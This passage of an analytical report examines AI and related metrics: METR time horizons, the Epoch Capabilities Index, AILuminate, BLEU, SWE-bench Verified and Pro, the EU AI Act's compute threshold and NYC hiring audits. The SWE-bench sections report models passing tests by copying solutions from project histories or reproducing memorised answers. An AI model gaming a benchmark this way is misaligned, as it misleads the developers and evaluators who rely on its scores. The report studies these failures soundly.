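Naam argues that the gap between the tests and real work is very large. At 80 per cent reliability, horizons projected for the companies' models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These comparisons support METR's warning about messy work, but the exact ratios are less convincing because Naam projected the models' horizons from another index instead of using METR's measurements. The 80 per cent standard is also sensitive to bad tasks. If a quarter of the jobs that employees hand to a model are impossible, it cannot reach 80 per cent on jobs of any length, however capable it is. METR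 (2026) gives a similar reason for not reporting 99 per cent horizons: if 2 per cent of the tasks were broken, every model's horizon would be zero.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Naam's projections use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. The ECI combines the results of 41 benchmarks into one scale, so Epoch AI can keep comparing models after they have saturated any single benchmark.

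The method estimates the capability of each model (*C*) and the difficulty of each benchmark (*D*) together. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *s* is how sharply that benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. To see how this joins tests together, set *s* to 1 and take three models. On an easy benchmark, model A scores 50 per cent and model B 88 per cent, so B is two units above A. On a hard benchmark, B scores 50 per cent and model C 88 per cent, so C is two units above B. A and C never took the same test, but the method puts C four units above A and predicts that A would score about 12 per cent on the hard benchmark.

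The two measures use similar statistics, but they are about different constructs.

| | Time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| What it claims to measure | Ability to complete software tasks without help | General capability |
| What makes a task or benchmark hard | People need longer to do it | Capable models score badly on it |
| Unit | Human working time | Points on an abstract scale |

Using human time ties METR's measure to something outside AI, but limits it to tasks that people have done or whose length experts can estimate. Epoch AI can add almost any benchmark to its ECI, but the result is harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian point out. ECI points have no meaning by themselves, so Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert a model's ECI into the score it would probably get on each benchmark.

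Measuring "general capability" is a much more ambitious aim than measuring the ability to complete software tasks. The index measures whatever the 41 benchmarks have in common. A single number also hides differences between models, because one can be better at mathematics and another at using tools. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. The index can still rank models correctly, but it is weak evidence of whether the best of them could do a particular job.

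Another criticism, made in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, is that one more point on an index like the ECI need not always represent the same improvement, whereas one more degree Celsius does. Epoch AI fixed the ECI's scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and a version of GPT-5 150. Unequal steps matter when people use the index to measure the speed of progress. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's November report on research speed-up at Anthropic found that the company's models had gained ECI points about twice as fast since October 2025. If points at the top of the scale are easier to gain than points lower down, some of that acceleration comes from the scale.

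Developers and testers were already using the index's component benchmarks when it launched. Epoch AI noted at the time that the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, so a company does not have to run a new test to get a score. This makes the index easier to adopt than most new metrics, but it also has the faults of the tests it combines.

### An industry consortium

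Companies and academics can also build a metric together before they ask anyone to use it. MLCommons, a consortium best known for tests of how fast computers run AI, formed a working group on AI safety in October 2023. The first participants included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and academics from Stanford, Chicago and Eindhoven.

The group released a trial version, 0.5, in April 2024. It listed 13 hazard categories but had tests for only seven, including violent crime, hate, and suicide and self-harm. It covered one situation, an adult chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant, and the group warned people not to use it to judge whether a system was safe. Releasing a draft with that warning let the group collect criticism before companies had scores to defend.

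MLCommons published version 1.0 in December 2024 under the name AILuminate. It tests 12 categories. Elections moved into a category for specialised advice, which also covers health, law and finance. Written rules specify which responses count as violations in each category, and AI models apply the rules to the system's answers. MLCommons wrote about 24,000 prompts and kept half secret for official tests.

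The group still had to decide how many violations were too many. It mostly avoided setting an absolute limit by comparing each system with a reference built from openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which were small for the time. The right-hand column below assumes that the reference gives 240 violating responses to 12,000 prompts.

| Grade | Violations compared with the reference | Violations in this example |
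|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | More than 720 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 and up to 3 times as many | 361 to 720 |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times as many | 120 to 360 |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | 12 to 119 |
| Excellent | Under 0.1 per cent of all responses | Fewer than 12 |

A relative scale is easier to agree on because nobody has to defend a particular rate of harm, but its grades are easy to misread. A parent who sees "Good" may think the system is safe for a child, when the grade means it is about as safe as the reference. Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, and none of the systems MLCommons graded at launch earned that grade.

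The paper on version 1.0 acknowledges several gaps. The prompts are single messages, as in most safety benchmarks, and none involve images or sound. The AI models that judge the answers also make mistakes. Because the benchmark counts only violations, a chatbot that refused every request would get the top grade, even though it would refuse to tell a frightened teenager where to find help.

### Speed, openness and objections

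METR could publish as soon as its own staff were satisfied, and newspapers and campaigners were citing the chart within about a year. MLCommons took 14 months to go from its first announcement to version 1.0, which is still fast compared with the three years ISO and IEC allow for a standard to reach the approval stage. A single group can also correct errors quickly, as METR did with its modelling mistake, while a consortium first has to persuade its members.

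MLCommons was more open than METR while designing its measure. People from different companies and universities could dispute a hazard category before anyone used it, while nobody outside METR had a comparable role in choosing its first tasks. After publication, though, METR's measure has been easier to check, because METR releases its analysis code and the results of its runs. Nguyen and Fithian could test a different curve without asking permission. An outsider who doubts an official AILuminate grade cannot repeat the test, because the prompts are secret. Secrecy is a reasonable way to prevent cheating, but it means that people have to trust the organisation that runs the test.

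AI companies have more opportunity to object than anyone else on either route. Their employees helped design AILuminate. METR depends on them for early access to models, and they can attach conditions to that access. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, although METR approved the final text. Users had no chance to edit that summary. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post about GPT-5.6 Sol. These conditions do not show that either company changed a conclusion.

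People outside METR can publish a criticism, reanalyse the data or build a rival measure. Reanalysis is becoming easier; ErnestScribbler, for example, used AI to write practically all the code for one. But a reanalysis can only correct calculations based on the tasks METR has already chosen. Someone who thinks METR chose the wrong tasks has to persuade METR to change them, or create new tasks and persuade everyone else to report results on them.

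## What goes wrong when a metric is fixed too early?

METR could correct its time horizon within months because it owned the measure. A metric gets harder to correct as other people start to depend on it. Researchers need it to compare new work with old, companies advertise their scores, and lawmakers may base legal duties on it. If the metric was immature when people started to rely on it, its faults can last for years.

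Waiting would not always have prevented the harm, though. Some metrics were poor choices from the start, and others were reasonable choices that nobody updated. Four cases help distinguish these explanations: a score for machine translation, a coding benchmark, a threshold in the EU's AI Act and a New York City law on hiring software.

### Five kinds of harm

The best-known danger is that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. This is called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them to control the economy.

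Part of the effect appears even when nobody cheats. Suppose a system's score is the sum of its ability and an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve. If a system scores *d* points above average, its expected advantage in ability is

*d* × (variance of ability)/(variance of ability + variance of error).

If ability and measurement error have equal variance across systems, a system that scores ten points above average can be expected to be only five points better than average. A buyer who picks the top scorer is therefore selecting partly for luck. Competition makes this worse when developers raise the score without raising the ability, for example by training on the test questions.

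Goodhart's law is often blamed for every failure of a metric, but at least four other things can go wrong.

| Harm | What happens | What would be evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation for the score | Scores rise faster than the property | Independent measures do not show the same improvement |
| Lock-in | People keep a metric because everyone already uses it | Better metrics exist and few people adopt them |
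| A shrinking concept | People treat the part that the metric covers as the whole | They draw broad conclusions from a narrow score |
| False assurance | A good result stops people from looking further | They claim more than the metric can support |
| An outdated rule | A rule stays in force after its factual basis has changed | Its cut-off no longer picks out the intended cases |

### BLEU and machine translation

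Researchers at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002. Until then, developers usually paid people to read a translation program's output to find out whether the program had improved. BLEU instead compares the output with a human translation, called the reference, and counts the *n-grams* (runs of *n* consecutive words) they share.

For runs of one, two, three and four words, the program calculates the share of the output's runs that also appear in the reference (*p*₁ to *p*₄). A run earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so an output that repeats "the" seven times gains little. The program then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies it by a *brevity penalty* (BP):

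BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Without the brevity penalty (BP), a system could score well by translating only the easy words. BP is 1 when the output has at least as many words as the reference. When the output is shorter, BP is e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the number of words in the reference and *c* is the number in the output.

Suppose the reference is "The medicine is safe for children." Software normally counts the full stop as a word, so the reference has seven words. The table shows the scores for three possible translations.

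| | "The medicine is not safe for children." | "The medicine is safe." | "Kids can take this drug safely." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words that match | 7 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 7 |
| Two-word runs | 5 of 7 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Three-word runs | 3 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Four-word runs | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| BLEU (out of 100) | 50 | 47 | 0 |

The translation that reverses the meaning gets the highest score, and the faithful paraphrase scores zero. Many programs replace the zeros with small values, which would raise the paraphrase's score to about 7.

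BLEU was designed to score whole test sets, and its scores for single sentences are erratic. Without the full stop, even the sentence with "not" would share no four-word run with the reference and would score zero. Over thousands of sentences, many such errors cancel out. The example is therefore a stronger argument against using BLEU to check a medicine leaflet than against using it to compare two translation systems.

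#### How long BLEU lasted

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from leading conferences between 2010 and 2020 that compared translation systems. BLEU scores appeared in 98.8 per cent of the papers, and 74.3 per cent relied on BLEU alone to judge quality, with no other metric or human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, the share relying on BLEU alone was 82.1 per cent.

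Over the decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics that matched human judgements better than BLEU. But 89 per cent of these metrics never appeared in a translation paper at the same conferences, apart from the papers that introduced them.

A laboratory that dropped BLEU could no longer compare its results with everyone else's, but this cannot fully explain the lock-in, because a laboratory could have reported both metrics with almost no extra work. Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers also found differences in BLEU easier to interpret than differences in a rarely used metric. Reviewers sometimes enforced the habit too. One wrote in 2017 of being "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported another metric and left out BLEU.

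People kept using BLEU because it let them compare results, but those comparisons were often unsound. Nearly 40 per cent of the papers in 2019 and 2020 copied scores from earlier work, but a BLEU score depends on how the software treats capitals and punctuation and splits text into words. When Marie and colleagues processed one system's Chinese-to-English output in several common ways, its score ranged from 36.6 to 39.5. Researchers had agreed to use BLEU without agreeing on how to calculate it. SacreBLEU, a free tool, had offered a standard version since 2018, but many researchers did not use it.

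BLEU could also rank the wrong system higher. In a 2020 Japanese-to-English translation competition, one system scored 1.1 BLEU points above another, a gap that most papers would have treated as clear evidence of better quality, but human judges preferred the lower-scoring one. This single example was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often BLEU is misleading. The review also does not measure whether tuning systems to raise BLEU made translations worse, so its evidence for Goodhart's law is much weaker than its evidence for lock-in.

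#### Testing the metrics

The translation community had a way to discover BLEU's faults. Since the late 2000s, the organisers of WMT, an annual machine-translation conference, have run *meta-evaluations*, which test the metrics themselves. They collect human judgements of many systems' translations and check which metrics agree best with those judgements. Of the 108 new metrics, 79 came from this exercise.

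For years the meta-evaluations had little effect on other researchers' papers. WMT's organisers became blunter and put "Stop Using BLEU" in the title of their 2022 report. They recommended neural metrics, such as COMET, which learn from human ratings of translations. Researchers now often report a neural metric, though many still report BLEU as well. The meta-evaluations helped to change practice, but only about twenty years after BLEU appeared.

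#### The case for BLEU

BLEU's defenders argue that it made rapid progress possible. Marie and colleagues accept that automatic metrics are very fast, nearly free and repeatable, and that BLEU is valid when people use it properly.

Suppose a laboratory uses a cheap metric to make 100 choices a year between two versions of its system, and the metric is right 80 per cent of the time. If each right choice gains one unit of quality and each wrong one loses a unit, the laboratory gains 60 units a year on average. Human judges might be right 95 per cent of the time, but if the laboratory can afford to have them make only ten choices a year, it gains nine units on average.

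This is a strong defence of BLEU in its early years, when new systems often differed a lot from old ones. It weakens as systems improve and their differences get subtler. If the metric is right only 55 per cent of the time, the laboratory gains ten units from its 100 choices, about the same as from the ten human comparisons. A metric that was a good choice when people adopted it can therefore become a poor one, even if nobody games it.

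### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to fix problems with SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code from before the bug was fixed, then writes a change to the code. It passes if the change satisfies hidden tests, which check that the bug is gone and nothing else has broken.

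Many of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. AI companies soon made the 500-problem version a standard part of their announcements.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent). One test required a specific function name that was not in the bug report. Another tested three repairs when the description included only one.

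The 59.4 per cent applies only to these difficult problems. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If the rest were sound, a model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, up from 74.9 per cent six months earlier, so models had little room left to improve by solving sound problems.

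Some of the improvement may have come from models having already seen the answers. The bug reports and repairs are public, and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number.

These demonstrations prove that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't measure how much this raised the models' scores. OpenAI had another model question them over as many as 15 turns, which is nothing like an ordinary test. A better clue to the effect on scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning referred to a feature from the software's release notes. The hidden tests required that feature, but the problem did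 not mention it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months.

OpenAI's criticism of this benchmark also applied to its own models, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "flawed". This matters because outsiders might question OpenAI's motives for abandoning a benchmark it competes on.

The scores lost their meaning without any developer having to cheat, unlike in the usual account of Goodhart's law, in which people chase a target. The benchmark's popularity still made this worse, because people discussed the test problems online and future models could learn from those discussions.

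#### The replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers report results on SWE-bench Pro until better tests were ready. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, had built it with harder tasks than those in SWE-bench Verified. According to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), it has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified has 500 in one. CAIS chose SWE-bench Pro to track coding ability on its public dashboard.

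The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review led by AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

If that estimate is right, at least ten of the 80 points came from broken tasks. Some tests were too weak to detect an incomplete repair. Others enforced requirements that the task didn't state, which a model could meet by guessing well or by having seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

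In a separate audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, the auditor judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, but the two are compatible because a task with a weak test is broken but still easy to pass. The auditor had reported the problems to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

OpenAI's choice of SWE-bench Pro is the clearest example of haste in the four cases. OpenAI had just learned that a careful review by three engineers per problem could miss many bad tests. It checked the replacement for contamination, but recommended it before auditing its tests in a similar way. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that SWE-bench Pro was imperfect, and developers who gave up one benchmark needed another to report results on.

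The mistake was also fairly easy to correct. OpenAI withdrew its advice in less than a year, and no regulator had to approve the change. It now hopes that experienced developers will write new problems for testing models. This would avoid many of the faults of reusing old bug reports, but it would cost more, and the problems might resemble real work less closely.

### A computing threshold in the AI Act

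The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning models that could cause harm on a large scale. These developers must test their models for such risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law therefore needs a way to decide which models have systemic risk.

Article 51 covers models with "high impact capabilities", which evaluators can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. In the text published by ai-act-law.eu, a model is also presumed to have these capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is one basic calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

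The amount of computation used in training was an attractive proxy for systemic risk when lawmakers negotiated the Act in 2023. Models that took more computation to train were usually more capable, and there was no agreed test of systemic risk. Developers can also estimate the computation before training starts, which gives them and the regulator time to prepare, whereas a benchmark score is available only once there is a model to test.

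There are two common ways to make the estimate. One starts from the model's design:

training operations ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve that prediction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

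The other method calculates the number of operations from the hardware. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, they perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations. At 35 per cent, the total would be 0.91 × 10^25, and the presumption would not apply. A model's legal status can therefore depend on an uncertain estimate of the chips' average speed.

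#### What the threshold misses

The more serious problem is that the relationship between computation and ability changes. Suppose a model with some dangerous skill took 4 × 10^25 operations to train in 2023, and better methods then halved the requirement every year. By 2026 a developer could produce the same skill with 0.5 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold.

The training computation threshold also ignores computation used after training, although many models answer harder questions correctly when they spend more computation on reasoning. It doesn't account for how many people use a model or how well its safeguards work either, and both affect the harm the model could do.

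The threshold can also include too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass it within months.

This does not necessarily make the threshold too low. If a model trained with 10^25 operations was dangerous enough to need supervision in 2023, the arrival of stronger models has not made it safer. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model that would have led the field in 2023 may no longer qualify. People therefore disagree about the concept as well as the threshold. Those who want to supervise every model above a fixed level of danger would keep the number, while those who want to supervise the leading models would raise it.

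#### Who can change it?

Lawmakers expected the threshold to go out of date. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend it when necessary, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through *delegated acts*, which it adopts itself and which the European Parliament and the Council can block but do not have to pass as new law. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not belong in the category.

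These are good safeguards, but "when necessary" sets no date for an update. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, and that by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. There is a reason to be cautious about changing it, because a company that plans a training run a year ahead needs to know which rules will apply. A fixed timetable for reviews would give companies most of that predictability without tying the law to a threshold from 2023.

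The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Most of the errors described here are predictable but have not been documented as causing harm. Even so, a company just above the threshold now has much more reason to care whether the threshold is in the right place.

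### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated tools that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion, and to publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The central metric is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = (a group's selection rate)/(the highest selection rate of any group)

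Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 50 and 40 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

US federal agencies use a rule of thumb, the *four-fifths rule*, to treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice may disadvantage a group. Local Law 144 does not adopt this or any other threshold. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the agency that enforces the law, confirms that employers need not take any particular action because of the results. Under this law, an employer could keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3, although doing so might violate other laws against discrimination.

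#### Do employers comply?

Few audits are easy to find. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists a person's judgement, for example because the employer gives its output more weight than any other criterion. Two companies can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has ignored the law or falls outside it.

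Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results, because a published ratio of 0.5 could help a rejected applicant sue. The published audits therefore probably show better results than audits as a whole.

The enforcement agency did little to fill the gap. In a December 2025 audit summarised in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The agency had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of them never reached the agency.

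The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It also has a more active commissioner, more money and more staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency asks.

#### What the ratio fails to show

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but the audits are less informative than they seem. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months for *Auditing the Audits*.

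Many hiring tools score applicants instead of accepting or rejecting them. For these tools, the auditor counts the share of each group that scores above the median, although few employers would interview half of all applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The official audit would report an impact ratio of 1, which means perfect equality. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and four women, the ratio for interviews is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25.

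Missing data can also hide a gap. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.8 for women, leaving out another 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/150 and their impact ratio 0.53. If it advanced all 50, the women's rate would be 90/150, higher than the men's, so the women's ratio would be 1 and the men's 0.83.

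When Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This test is extreme because it assumes that every applicant with missing data belongs to one group. Under the more realistic assumption that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28 per cent. Missing data is a serious problem under either assumption.

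Auditors did not even apply the formula consistently. A group's rate cannot be higher than the highest rate, so no impact ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54 per cent of the audits included at least one ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups to consider when finding the highest rate. The rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, which could be as many as 99 people in a pool of 5,000 applicants.

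Auditors also had a lot of freedom over the data. They could combine results from several employers, so a company's published audit might reveal little about its own hiring. If there was too little real data, they could use test data, for which the city set no standards. Some used scores from a random-number generator, which can't show how the tool treats people. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave auditors to decide how to examine a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

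Even a perfectly calculated impact ratio would cover only part of what people mean by bias. A tool that chose candidates at random would have a ratio close to 1 but would be useless for finding good candidates. The ratio does not show whether the tool rejects more qualified people from one group than from another, and it can conflict with other fairness metrics. The law also does not require figures on age, disability or pregnancy.

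#### From a ratio to a clean bill of health

The metric's narrowness matters more because some people describe its results too broadly. When the law took effect, news reports suggested that companies would have to prove their software was free from racial and gender bias. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no case in which that auditor had declared a failure.

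Readers can also make the opposite mistake and read too much into a low ratio. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits, but this does not mean that half of the tools discriminate, because each audit can report many ratios. Wright and colleagues' smaller sample had about 30 ratios per report, and only 4 per cent of the ratios were below 0.8. An audit with 20 independent ratios, each with a 4 per cent chance of being low, would have a 56 per cent chance of containing at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will come from small groups, where a few applicants can change the ratio a lot. A reader needs to know the size of each group and whether the gap persists before concluding that a tool is unfair.

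### Was early timing to blame?

One way to judge is to ask what would have happened if people had waited.

| Case | Main harm | Would waiting have helped? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Lock-in | Probably not | Researchers ignored better metrics |
| SWE-bench Verified | Inflated scores | Only partly | Public answers and faulty tests |
| SWE-bench Pro | Misleading progress | Yes, long enough for an audit | A hasty recommendation |
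| 10^25 operations | An outdated rule | Only partly | No fixed date for revision |
| Impact ratio | False assurance | No | A poor fit, wide discretion and weak enforcement |

The harm from BLEU came in the years when better metrics existed but few people used them. If IBM's researchers had waited until 2010 to publish BLEU, the field would have lost eight years of cheap experiments and might not have gained a better metric, since later researchers developed theirs partly by trying to beat BLEU.

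A longer review might have caught more of the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, but it could not have kept public answers out of later models' training data. Any benchmark built from public code will probably become less reliable with age, so its creators need to plan for its retirement. By contrast, an audit of SWE-bench Pro before the recommendation could have found many of the broken tasks that the later audit found.

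The EU's lawmakers set a threshold early, while the relationship between computation and ability was changing quickly. A threshold set later would also have gone out of date, because the methods keep improving. The weakness is that the Commission can amend the threshold but isn't obliged to do so by a particular date.

New York is the weakest example of a metric fixed in haste. The city adopted a comparison of selection rates that federal agencies had used for decades. It also held two rounds of public comment and delayed the law twice. More time would not have made the median a realistic cut-off for a job interview, or given the public a central register of audits.

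These four cases offer surprisingly little direct evidence of optimisation for the score, the harm that people mention most. The clearest example is SWE-bench Pro, where models copied solutions from project histories. Employers who withhold bad audits are also managing what the public sees, but nobody knows how many do so. Goodhart's law may still be important, because deliberate gaming is hard to detect and four cases are not a representative sample. The cases do suggest that people who guard only against cheating will overlook more ordinary failures, such as a test nobody checked or a threshold nobody updated.

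Making metrics easier to revise also gives interested parties more chances to influence them. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying helped shape which hiring tools New York's law covers. An AI company that wanted fewer duties would have a similar reason to argue for a higher computing threshold, whether or not the evidence supported one. A scheduled review would limit this risk only if the Commission also stated publicly what evidence would justify a change before it heard from the affected companies.

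## What does it cost to have no agreed metric?

Companies and governments keep making decisions while they wait for an agreed metric, and each picks its own measure or does without one. Companies preparing for the AI Act were in this position while its standards were late. Some people might still advise waiting until a metric is ready, because BLEU stayed in use long after it stopped being useful.

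A more urgent case is how much AI speeds up AI research. If AI systems help to build better ones, which then help even more, progress could become very fast. People who fear losing control of this process, called *recursive self-improvement*, want rules to slow it down. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists some recent proposals, including checkpoints at set levels of capability and a mandatory delay before a company may use a new model in its own research. Whoever enforces such rules will want to know how much AI is contributing, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

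### Four measures from late 2026

OpenAI estimates how often AI agents finish the work its researchers give them, most recently in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Google DeepMind tracks its models on an internal capability index and counts the code changes that need a person, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn compared how well Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, and human experts choose experiments. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic.

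| Source | Quantity | Method | Result | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete unaided | Estimate from tasks that its own researchers handed over | 46% in October, up from 23% in March | Whether research as a whole went faster |
| Google DeepMind | Growth of a capability index, and share of code changes needing a person | Internal records | Steady growth, and about 88% of changes | How fast progress would have been without AI |
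| *TasteVal* | Progress per unit of computing power spent on experiments | Eight open-ended tasks, with a fixed coding agent to run the experiments | 2.3 times the best of 24 experts' attempts on each task | Whether the advantage holds in a laboratory's longer projects |
| Lifland and colleagues | Speed of progress at Anthropic that is due to AI | Calculation from METR's estimates | 1.7 times the earlier pace | Whether other companies have sped up |

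OpenAI's 46 per cent covers very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to give the agent. Suppose they give it 100 easy tasks and it completes 80. They are impressed, so the next month they give it another 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and it completes 80 of the easy tasks and 30 of the hard ones. Its success rate has fallen from 80 to 55 per cent, although it did more useful work. OpenAI reduces this problem by grouping tasks by how long they would take a person, but tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty.

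Google DeepMind's steady index is evidence against a sudden acceleration there, but AI could have kept progress from slowing as the problems got harder. In October, the company reported no significant speed-up and credited one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. In November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Without an agreed measure, outsiders have no good way to tell whether the company's research or its position changed.

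*TasteVal* tests judgement, which many people expect to be the last part of research that AI takes over. Anthropic has built a different test of judgement, confusingly named TASTE. It has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model scores by choosing the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the answers 77 per cent of the time. A model with better judgement than the researchers could lose points on TASTE whenever it disagreed with them, but it would do well on *TasteVal* if its experiments worked, so success on one test doesn't guarantee success on the other.

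### Where the 1.7 comes from

The AI Futures Project started from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and made no measurements of its own inside Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on unreleased models. They then used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how quickly the company's models had gained points since October 2025 with the rate over the 19 months before that.

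*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the recent rate of progress was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Since 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the earlier one, which is the forecasters' figure.

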